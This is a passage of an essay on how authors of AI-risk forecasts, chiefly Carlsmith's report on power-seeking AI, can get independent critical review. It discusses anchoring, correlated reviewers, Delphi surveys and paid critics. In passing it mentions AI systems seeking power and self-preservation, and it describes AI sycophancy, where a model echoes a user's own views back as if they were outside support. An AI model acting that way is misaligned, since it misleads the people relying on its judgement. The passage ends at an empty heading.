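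The form then went through the report in order. For most of the argument, reviewers said whether they found the reasoning persuasive and gave a probability for each premise. A reviewer may think that Carlsmith argues badly for a premise that is true for other reasons, in which case Carlsmith should rewrite the section and keep his probability. Or the reviewer may find the reasoning sensible but much weaker than Carlsmith does, in which case the probability is in dispute. An author who asks only for general comments may not be able to tell which objection a critic is making.

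The first premise was about when such systems will be possible. Reviewers could comment on its definitions and give it a probability, but the form had no question about whether the argument was persuasive. Carlsmith had hardly argued for this premise, leaving it to other reports. Aschenbrenner gave it 25% instead of Carlsmith's 65%, which lowered his total more than any of his other changes did. He wrote that he would have liked more discussion of what AI would look like before such systems are possible.

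Near the end, reviewers gave their own overall probability of catastrophe. They also said whether Open Philanthropy could publish their answers and use their names. It preferred to name reviewers because it thought names give readers more context, but it let them stay anonymous. Muehlhauser had already observed that experts will often speak frankly only if nobody quotes them by name.

Carlsmith collected the published answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Two reviewers chose to be anonymous, and he identified them only as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. Carlsmith mentioned this in the post, and any author should do the same, because the published reviews will give a misleading picture of what the author heard if critics who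 fear embarrassment are more likely to withhold theirs.

### Reviewers who have seen the author's numbers

The report that reviewers read contained all six of Carlsmith's probabilities and their product. The form listed them again just before the question about the reviewer's own overall estimate. Seeing his numbers first makes reviewers more likely to anchor on them.

Aschenbrenner kept three of Carlsmith's six probabilities unchanged. He wrote of the second premise that Carlsmith "gives 80%; that seems right to me", and he accepted 40% for the third and 65% for the fourth. When he disagreed, he put Carlsmith's figure beside his own, as in "20%? (vs. Joe's 40%)".

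He probably used Carlsmith's figures as defaults and changed them only where he had an objection, which is a sensible way to fill in a long form, though he may have reached the same three numbers independently. Anchoring didn't stop him from disagreeing, since his overall estimate was about a tenth of Carlsmith's. But his agreement on three premises shows only that he had no strong objection to them. If ten reviewers had done the same, the author would not have ten independent estimates of 80%.

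A reviewer can accept a number and still disagree about what it measures. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise but said that the vast majority of it covered systems whose goals are slightly wrong, such as one that promotes economic growth and neglects opera. For the fifth premise, he counted mostly the takeovers he would regard as catastrophic, so his 20% and Carlsmith's 40% were estimates of different things. Nate Soares did something similar in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He replaced Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system with a broader one and warned that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement.

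Carlsmith conceded that he had not worded his premises precisely enough for real forecasting, but he worried that very exact wording would exclude scenarios that ought to count. A form can reduce this ambiguity by having reviewers describe, in a sentence, a future in which the premise is true and one in which it is false.

Removing the numbers takes less effort. An author can send reviewers a copy of the draft with every probability deleted, collect their estimates, and then send the full version and ask what they would change. The author's arguments will still influence their estimates, as they should. This method is less convenient for the author, because reviewers can't object to the numbers until the second round, and some who would have answered one email may not answer two.

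### Whether a chain of premises makes the risk look too small

Some of the most worried reviewers objected to the form of the argument as well as the numbers. They thought splitting a forecast into many steps and multiplying the probabilities tends to produce an answer that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three ways it can happen.

People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, because it feels overconfident. Suppose six premises each deserve 95%, but the author never goes above 85%:

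0.95⁶ ≈ 74%, while 0.85⁶ ≈ 38%.

With three premises instead of six, the same caution would reduce the answer only from about 86% to about 61%. So the answer can depend on how many premises the author happened to split the argument into.

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI carelessly. If they are careless, each of two failures has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Before knowing which kind of world this is, anyone should give each failure 50%. Multiplying those figures gives 25%. But the chance of both failures is

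0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41, or 41%.

The first failure is evidence that people are careless, so the probability of the second should be 82%, not 50%. Similarly, a reviewer estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite the warnings. Carlsmith tried to do this and wrote that things would be "looking dire" by then, though he still gave humanity better than even odds of recovering.

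The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, for example if a scientist builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith accepts this, so he calls his total a lower bound. He doubts the true probability is much higher, because he thinks his premises cover most of the ways this kind of catastrophe could happen.

Soares used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from an appendix by Carlsmith. His probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% gave a 77% chance of catastrophe. He thought even that was too low, partly because he had written the numbers down quickly without properly allowing for the multiple-stage problem. He also disagrees with the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which many things must go wrong before humanity loses control, and one piece of luck anywhere in the chain prevents it. Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive.

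Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report in 2022, made a related point by comparing the problem to board games, where good players think about which positions would let them win. He thought readers of Carlsmith's premises would tend to ask how likely a particular AI system is to take over, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no developer releases a system that could. With enough developers, a very high probability of failing to reach that state may be reasonable, but people find such probabilities uncomfortable to write down. Carlsmith agreed that this safe state is important and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too much else, including wars and human misuse of AI.

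Carlsmith's main reply to the multiple-stage objection is that the alternatives can mislead too. If an author compresses an argument into one or two premises, readers may not notice how many separate things have to happen, and some events really do require many conditions. A commenter on his forum post added that good forecasters often break questions into steps for this reason. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of a dramatic event, such as a war, after something suggestive, such as a border clash, and thinking through the steps usually lowers their estimates. The same commenter warned that the opposite structure can also mislead, because someone who lists several routes to disaster, each not too improbable, can easily conclude that disaster is almost certain.

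Carlsmith also rewrote the argument to see if his answer changed. His three-premise version combined probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Versions framed around whether humanity would avoid each step gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He didn't think this removed much of the bias, since he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The reworded versions also don't address Soares's objection, because in all of them one step going well is enough for safety.

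Reviewers' answers provide somewhat better evidence. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reviewer named Ben wrote that he was surprised his premise probabilities implied a risk of 0.4%. He would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent, and suspected that the long chain of premises had lowered his answer. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his numbers, for reasons related to the same fallacy. So the effect seems real for at least some people, but it can't account for most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares himself thought a gap that large implied a substantial disagreement about AI.

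The original form could not reliably detect the problem. It included a question about the overall probability, but Aschenbrenner answered it by simply multiplying his six numbers. When Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, it also described the possible bias and asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly and, if so, in which direction.

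That is an improvement, but forecasters answered the question after they had worked through the premises, so the product could anchor their answers. They could also tell from the wording which way the bias probably runs, and this may have led some to report it. A cleaner test would be to ask for the overall probability before the reviewer sees any premises, and leave the comparison to the author. If the two figures differ by a factor of five, the author can ask the reviewer which one they believe and why.

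### Independent answers and anonymous rounds

Open Philanthropy's reviewers emailed their forms separately, so none of them had to answer in front of the others. Experimental evidence supports this approach. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. When students could see others' estimates, their answers moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. An author who gathers reviewers in one meeting may therefore get agreement that looks like confirmation. It is safer to collect written answers before the discussion.

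Discussion is useful because reviewers know different things. The Delphi method tries to keep the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment. Experts answer a questionnaire alone, then see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to the most eminent among them.

A large recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk from AI, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated most aspects of a risk only if they knew about that risk, so the number of ratings for each risk ranged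 from 34 to 163.

For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who expected moderate harm but saw a small chance of disaster could record both beliefs. Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments. By the end, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. The threshold for catastrophic harm, which included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, was far lower than Carlsmith's.

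The experts had no author's estimate to anchor them in the first round. The researchers also kept one scenario vague. They asked experts to suppose that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks, but gave no budget because a figure might have anchored the answers. As a result, different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Later rounds can distort the answers in other ways. Experts could see where most of the group stood, which may have drawn some of them towards the middle and so exaggerated agreement. The researchers also filled in each person's previous answers to save time, so anyone who did nothing resubmitted their old answers, even if they had changed their mind. Nobody can tell from the final averages how far these effects cancel out. Anyone who uses this format should keep the first-round answers and publish them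 beside the final ones.

Saeri and colleagues also tested their questions before the study began, which anyone writing a single report could easily do too. They asked six experts to think aloud while using the severity scale. This showed that the original threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but this left a loss of $50 billion without a category. One of the 24 risks concerned harm to AI systems themselves, and experts wrote in the comment boxes that they didn't know how to apply a scale designed for harm to people. Without those comments, the low ratings would have looked like a considered judgement that the issue was unimportant.

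The Delphi format suits questions such as which risks to deal with first. It is less suited to testing one author's argument, because the experts respond to a list of topics rather than to reasoning they can challenge. It also didn't resolve the largest disagreements. Experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that other methods, such as adversarial collaboration, might do more to settle this. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

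An author with a dozen reviewers can borrow the useful parts of the Delphi method. Reviewers answer alone, a colleague collects the forms and circulates the reasons without names, and each reviewer gets one chance to revise their answers. Reviewers can still choose to put their names to the published version. Many of the experts in the Delphi study are listed as authors on the paper, although their individual answers remain anonymous.

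### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

Some critics think authors shouldn't put numbers on these questions, at least not for governments to use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that people trust a probability because they assume a sound method produced it. If the two announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence. They think readers forget to ask for evidence when the subject is AI.

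They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and they think comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are no help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Another is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, with some help from past data, because only physics is involved, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgement, which in their view can only be a guess. A government owes people a better justification than a guess when it restricts what they may do, for instance by banning the release of certain AI models.

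Numbers can serve a more modest purpose in a review than the one critics attack. Carlsmith asked readers to hold his probabilities "very lightly" and said he gave them mainly to communicate his views and make disagreement more productive. Without numbers, reviewers have to rely on words such as "plausible" or "significant risk", which, as Muehlhauser points out, different readers interpret differently. Two people can agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" when one means 20% and the other means one in a million, and so see no reason to keep talking. A table of their probabilities for each premise would show them within minutes where they disagree.

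Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. When they republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and mentioned that Narayanan advises a project that regularly surveys experts about AI.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how people use a number after the review. Carlsmith warned that his 5% estimate was unstable, but people who repeat an estimate rarely repeat the warnings. Authors can't control how others quote them, but they can make careless quotation harder. Carlsmith put his 5% in the abstract and his range of 0.1% to 40% in a footnote. If he had also put the range in the abstract and explained there that the figures rest on personal judgement, policymakers would have had a fairer idea of what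 he knew.

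## Choosing reviewers and getting critics to take part

A well-designed form is of little use if everyone who fills it in makes the same mistake. Carlsmith knew many thoughtful people who could read his draft, but most of them already shared his concern about AI. Five more such readers might have improved the text, but a well-informed sceptic could have raised an objection that none of them believed.

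### Why opposite mistakes help

Suppose several people forecast the same quantity and someone averages their answers. The error of the average depends on how wrong the forecasters are individually and how much they differ:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Researchers call this equation the diversity prediction theorem. It is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers.

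Say that an AI milestone turns out to be 10 years away, and that two pairs of people had tried to predict it.

| Forecasts (years) | Average forecast | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 14 | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| 14 and 16 | 15 | 26 | 1 | 25 |

Each pair contains one person who was wrong by 4 years and one who was wrong by 6, so neither pair had better individual guessers. The people who said 4 and 14 erred in opposite directions, so their mistakes almost cancelled out when averaged. The people who said 14 and 16 both guessed too high, so averaging barely helped.

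Suppose the pair who said 14 and 16 can consult a third person. Someone who says 4 is no more accurate than the person who said 16, but adding their answer cuts the squared error of the group's average from 25 to about 2. Someone who says 40 disagrees even more, but adding their answer raises the squared error to about 178. An author should therefore look for people who are about as well informed as the existing reviewers but likely to make different mistakes, rather than choosing people only because their views are extreme.

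More varied groups are not reliably more accurate in practice. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested several explanations of why groups predict well, including the diversity theorem, on a long-running survey of professional US economic forecasters, and the data supported none of them. One possible reason is that groups with more varied forecasts also tend to have more bad forecasts.

Averaging is also less useful for an event that either happens or doesn't. The average of Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% is 41%, but 5% will have been the better forecast if no catastrophe occurs, and 77% if one does. The average only protects against picking the wrong one. For a question like this, opposed reviewers are useful mainly because they look for faults in different places.

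### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

People can disagree about the final number and still share a mistaken assumption, so it helps to consider how their errors are related. The correlation between two people's errors, written ρ, is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For n reviewers whose errors all have the same correlation, that smaller number is

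n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the expected squared error of an average. If each forecaster alone has an expected squared error of σ², the average of m independent forecasters has one of σ²/m. When forecasters are correlated, the shared part of their errors does not cancel, so the average of n forecasters has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, as *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) shows. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the formula.

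For twelve reviewers, a correlation of 0.6 gives 12/7.6, or about 1.6 independent reviewers. A correlation of 0.1 gives 12/2.1, or about 5.7.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 6 reviewers | 12 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, a bound that also appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012). Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth more than any number of reviewers with a correlation of 0.6. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein call Clemen and Winkler's result surprising, because an additional correlated expert usually adds very little. A thirteenth reviewer in the group with a correlation of 0.6 would add less than a hundredth of an independent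 reviewer.

An outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add the equivalent of one independent reviewer, raising the total from 1.6 to 2.6, but only if the author gives the outsider about 39% of the weight. In a plain average of all thirteen people, the outsider gets one thirteenth of the weight and the panel is equivalent to only 1.8 independent reviewers. An author who reports that "twelve of thirteen reviewers agreed" makes the same mistake by counting every reviewer equally.

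The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the author weights them equally. Clemen and Winkler paid particular attention to errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but Diebold and colleagues derive the expression for the squared error without assuming one. They also show that if accuracy and correlation vary, the same expression with average values still describes the average panel of a given size. A more important assumption for AI risk is that reviewers don't lean consistently towards alarm or calm. If they do, adding more of them won't remove the lean.

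Authors also cannot measure ρ for forecasts of catastrophe, because that requires a record of past errors. Such records exist for economists, and Diebold and colleagues used the survey of professional forecasters to estimate correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth. At 0.8, twelve economists give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Five to ten forecasters gave most of the benefit of averaging. People who forecast AI may be more or less alike than economists, but an author can at least ask where they trained and what they have read.

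### Whom to ask

One way to reduce the correlation is to invite people from different professions. The steps of Carlsmith's argument suggest which ones.

Machine-learning researchers know how current systems behave and why they fail, so they are well placed to judge whether AI will soon be able to plan and do science, and how hard it is to train a system not to pursue unintended goals. They can also tell an author when an alarming experiment used an unusual set-up. Few of them have studied how governments or companies respond to accidents, so their views on whether society would correct a problem in time deserve no special weight.

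Economists can test claims about incentives, such as Carlsmith's second premise that companies will have strong reasons to build systems that plan. They also bring evidence that computer scientists rarely consider. *AGI and the EMH*, by Basil Halperin and two co-authors, used financial markets to question whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, is close. People who expected either explosive growth or extinction within 30 years would have less reason to save, which should push up long-term interest rates. The paper concluded from those rates that investors expected neither. This argument requires no judgement about neural networks, but it assumes that investors have thought about the question properly.

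A philosopher will check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether a key term changes meaning during the argument. "Seeking power", for instance, could describe a chess program that prefers positions with more available moves, or a system that copies itself to escape its owners. Evidence of the first may give little reason to expect the second. Philosophers are also the natural reviewers for Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, because it is partly a claim about what has value.

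Superforecasters have practice assigning probabilities, and few have careers that depend on the answer. But they may not be better than specialists at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. None of those questions was about the distant future, so the result is only a limited guide to how accurate their forecasts for 2070 would be.

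Finally, an author can approach committed critics, who have already argued publicly against the author's view. An author alarmed about AI risk might ask a researcher who calls the worry science fiction, while a less worried author might ask Yudkowsky or Soares. Committed critics know where the argument is weakest and will read it more closely than most reviewers. But Tetlock's experiments on commitment suggest that people find it harder to concede a point after taking a public position. An author might therefore ask these critics for their best objections, and ask someone with less at stake whether the author's replies answer them.

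### What AI researchers believe about safety

Readers often give most weight to the opinions of people who build AI, and two surveys indicate what an author can expect from them.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had recently published work on AI. About 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Someone whose main worry is malicious use may still think extinction is possible, so the 3% does not measure how many dismiss it. The answers date from the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Still, they suggest that many machine-learning reviewers will start by asking why the author chose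 this risk rather than another.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about specific objections. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% in AI safety. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

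Because these beliefs go together, three reviewers who all see AI as a tool may all raise the same objection. An author can check for this by asking possible reviewers a question or two from Field's list before inviting them. The clusters are tendencies, though, and many experts hold mixed views. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both.

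Field also asked the experts how well they knew terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% knew at most its name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

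Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though it will appeal to authors who are worried about AI. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme.

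Another part of the survey tested the explanation more directly. Field gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked about their beliefs before and after. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small for Field to rule out chance. The test was weak because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Even so, an author shouldn't expect a good explanation to persuade most sceptics.

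The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than other experts about some technical ideas in machine learning. An author can partly address these gaps by attaching a page of plain definitions to the draft and asking reviewers which of the main arguments they had seen before. If a reviewer still objects after understanding the argument, unfamiliarity doesn't explain the objection.

### Why good critics often stay away

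Most authors find reviewers among people they know or people their acquaintances recommend. This saves time, but these reviewers tend to have read the same things as the author. Authors are also naturally drawn to critics who use their terms and accept most of their assumptions. Such critics are easier to understand and more polite, but less likely to question an assumption that the author's whole circle shares.

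Inviting strangers doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who accept are not a random sample. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to spend months writing about it, while someone who thinks the worry is baseless may read an article, find it unconvincing and return to their own work. This motivation gap can distort a whole literature.

Suppose 1,000 experts read the case for AI catastrophe, and 900 find it weak. If one in a hundred of these sceptics writes a serious reply, and one in five of the 100 who were persuaded writes a serious defence, a newcomer will find nine criticisms and 20 defences, even though 90% of the experts found the case weak. The defenders are also more likely to work on the subject for a living, which gives them time to improve their arguments and answer objections.

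People who do write against a view they consider baseless often have another motive, such as disliking its supporters, fearing the policies it leads to, or enjoying mocking it. Their work can be careless or hostile, and a worried author who reads it may conclude that the other side has no good arguments. But if the sceptics with good arguments mostly stayed silent, the published criticism would look equally weak whether or not the worry was sound, so weak criticism is poor evidence for the view it attacks.

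Some numbers make this clearer. Suppose a strong published rebuttal would exist 30% of the time if a claim were false, and 10% of the time if it were true. Someone who starts at even odds, searches thoroughly and finds no strong rebuttal should move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

Finding no strong rebuttal of a claim would be much better evidence for it if false claims were nearly certain to draw one, as they may be in a crowded scientific field.

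A motivation gap doesn't show that the quieter side is right. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared far more about the question than those who dismissed the warning, and they were correct. The people raising an alarm aren't always the more motivated side, either. Oil companies had large sums at stake in climate policy, and the case against climate science became well funded and polished. AI companies could pay for similar work if regulation threatened their profits. Some academics enjoy taking apart a bad argument whatever the stakes, so the gap is probably smaller among them.

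If an author concludes that AI is safe, worried reviewers will come forward without much encouragement, but many may raise the same objection. The author then needs to choose among them, so that ten replies based on the same essay aren't counted as ten independent objections.

Authors can make it easier for indifferent people to take part by asking for less, since a sceptic who would never read 200 pages might spend two hours on one premise. Critics who decline can often name someone else. Authors should expect many refusals, since only about 10% of the people Field approached completed a questionnaire that took minutes, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%. They should record who refused, as Carlsmith did when he mentioned the review he could not publish. If no sceptic will write a review, an author can copy out the arguments from a hostile article, leaving out the insults,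 and answer them.

### Paying people to disagree

Money can also motivate critics who would otherwise be less inclined to take part. Funders concerned about AI have tried fees, which reviewers receive whatever they conclude, and prizes, which go only to work that impresses the judges.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. They answered his questions and predicted when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. This arrangement recruited reviewers for their forecasting record instead of their interest in AI, and their pay did not depend on persuading the funder. However, Good Judgment sells forecasts and had worked for Open Philanthropy before, so it had some reason to keep its client happy. This is less of a problem when the client wants criticism instead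 of reassurance, because honest reviews are then more likely to please it.

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered much larger sums. It published three of its probability estimates and promised $500,000 for any new analysis that moved one of them past a stated threshold.

| Question | Starting estimate | Prize for moving it down to | Prize for moving it up to |
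|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The reward rose to $1.5 million for moving the estimated probability of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one, even if it moved no estimate past a threshold. Other useful entries could win smaller prizes.

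Publishing thresholds in advance made it harder for the fund to decide afterwards that a successful argument had been unimportant. But the thresholds required stronger evidence from entrants who thought the fund underestimated the risk. Lowering a 15% estimate to 7% divides the odds by about 2.3, while raising it to 35% multiplies them by about 3. For the largest prize, a sceptic had to change the odds by a factor of nearly 6, and a worried entrant by a factor of 17.

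Entrants had to change the minds of the same people who judged their entries. The estimates were Nick Beckstead's, who worked at the fund, and the fund acknowledged that outsiders might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that this was a mistake. It therefore planned to have superforecasters, whom it described as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people," review some of the entries independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of its largest prizes, the entrant could receive at least $200,000.

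Some commenters on the Future Fund's announcement also pointed out that an entrant could show that the fund was working on the wrong part of the AI problem, or that another cause mattered more, without changing any of the three probabilities. Another commenter said that entrants could not tell why the fund held its views, so they might attack arguments it had never relied on. The fund might then treat an unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right. Beckstead had outlined his reasons, and the fund later clarified some rules, but an unclaimed prize in any bounty may only mean that few good critics entered. An academic with a 2% chance of winning $500,000 would be risking weeks of work for an expected $10,000, and might reasonably prefer a guaranteed $5,000.

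The experiment never reached a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Some critical essays had appeared by then. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists one by Katja Grace on counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, and one by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI won't take over the world through superior long-range strategy. Nobody can tell whether the three would have written these essays without the prize.

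Beckstead encouraged entrants to send their work to a smaller contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. Open Philanthropy planned to share $225,000 among six essays on whether AGI would arrive by 2043, or on the risk of losing control of it if it arrived by 2070. The contest set no numerical thresholds. Open Philanthropy wanted new considerations that could influence its views, so a useful essay could win without overturning them. *AGI and the EMH*, the essay about interest rates, won one of the $50,000 first prizes.

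Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views on AI came from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated existential risks. Open Philanthropy had not funded that tournament, though it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's other research. Prizes can thus reward existing criticism as well as encourage more of it.

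The contest and the superforecaster contract cost almost the same. For someone testing a single report, the contract is the better model because it guarantees answers to the author's questions from people who would not have volunteered, though a contest may turn up an argument that the author would never have thought to ask about. Most authors have far less money, but a few hundred dollars might still persuade an economist to spend a day on one premise. The author should agree the fee beforehand, pay it whatever the reviewer concludes, and mention it when publishing the review.

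### AI systems as reviewers

By 2026, authors could also get a quick and cheap second opinion from an AI system. The best systems predict ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. According to the same article, a human superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI service charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

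In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, objecting that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with human predictions collected in 2024. The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The Metaculus result doesn't depend on that comparison, although the human entrants there were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

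Carlsmith's premises differ in two ways from the questions in these tests, which resolve within months. Each premise after the first is conditional on the earlier ones. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The premises also concern decades of unprecedented change, for which there is no record of accuracy, and forecasters of every kind have tended to underestimate AI progress.

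*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) shows how easily someone can dismiss an unwelcome answer. Alexander asked two AI forecasting services how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. People who shared his views were putting much of their money and energy into getting such a treaty. The services' estimates were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable. That may well be true, but he admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his worldview.

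Agreement among AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many AI forecasters run on the same few language models and draw on the same websites, so their errors are probably highly correlated. Twelve reviews from one model provide little more evidence than one review, because the correlation between their errors, ρ, is close to 1. Models from different companies may be somewhat more independent.

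A bigger problem for an author is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Alexander says that, at worst, a model infers the user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeats it. An author who has spent months discussing AI risk with a chatbot could therefore get their own view back in fluent prose and mistake it for outside support. A model will attack the draft if asked, but it is then playing an assigned role, like the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments.

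An author who uses an AI model as a reviewer can take some easy precautions, such as starting a new conversation with no stored history, presenting the draft as a stranger's, and removing the probabilities from it. They can also write two versions, one concluding that the risk is 5% and one that it is 50%, and submit them separately. If the model rates both as persuasive, or its own estimate follows the number in each version, its approval is little evidence that the conclusion is right.

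Specific objections are more useful than approval because the author can check them. An AI system may point to an economic study or historical case the author doesn't know. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says a model can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. It also warns that these systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that human forecasters would make. An author can use AI systems to find wrong citations, faulty arithmetic and obvious objections before approaching human reviewers, who can then spend their limited time on harder questions.

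## Finding where reviewers disagree with the author

The author has to work out which parts of the argument the reviewers dispute, and their overall estimates are a poor guide to this. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner gave similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 0.4% and 0.5%, but for different reasons. Garfinkel mainly doubted that it would be hard to build AI that doesn't seek power, while Aschenbrenner mainly expected people to stop a dangerous system before it got out of hand. A good reply to one of them might therefore not persuade the other.

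### Twelve reviews, premise by premise

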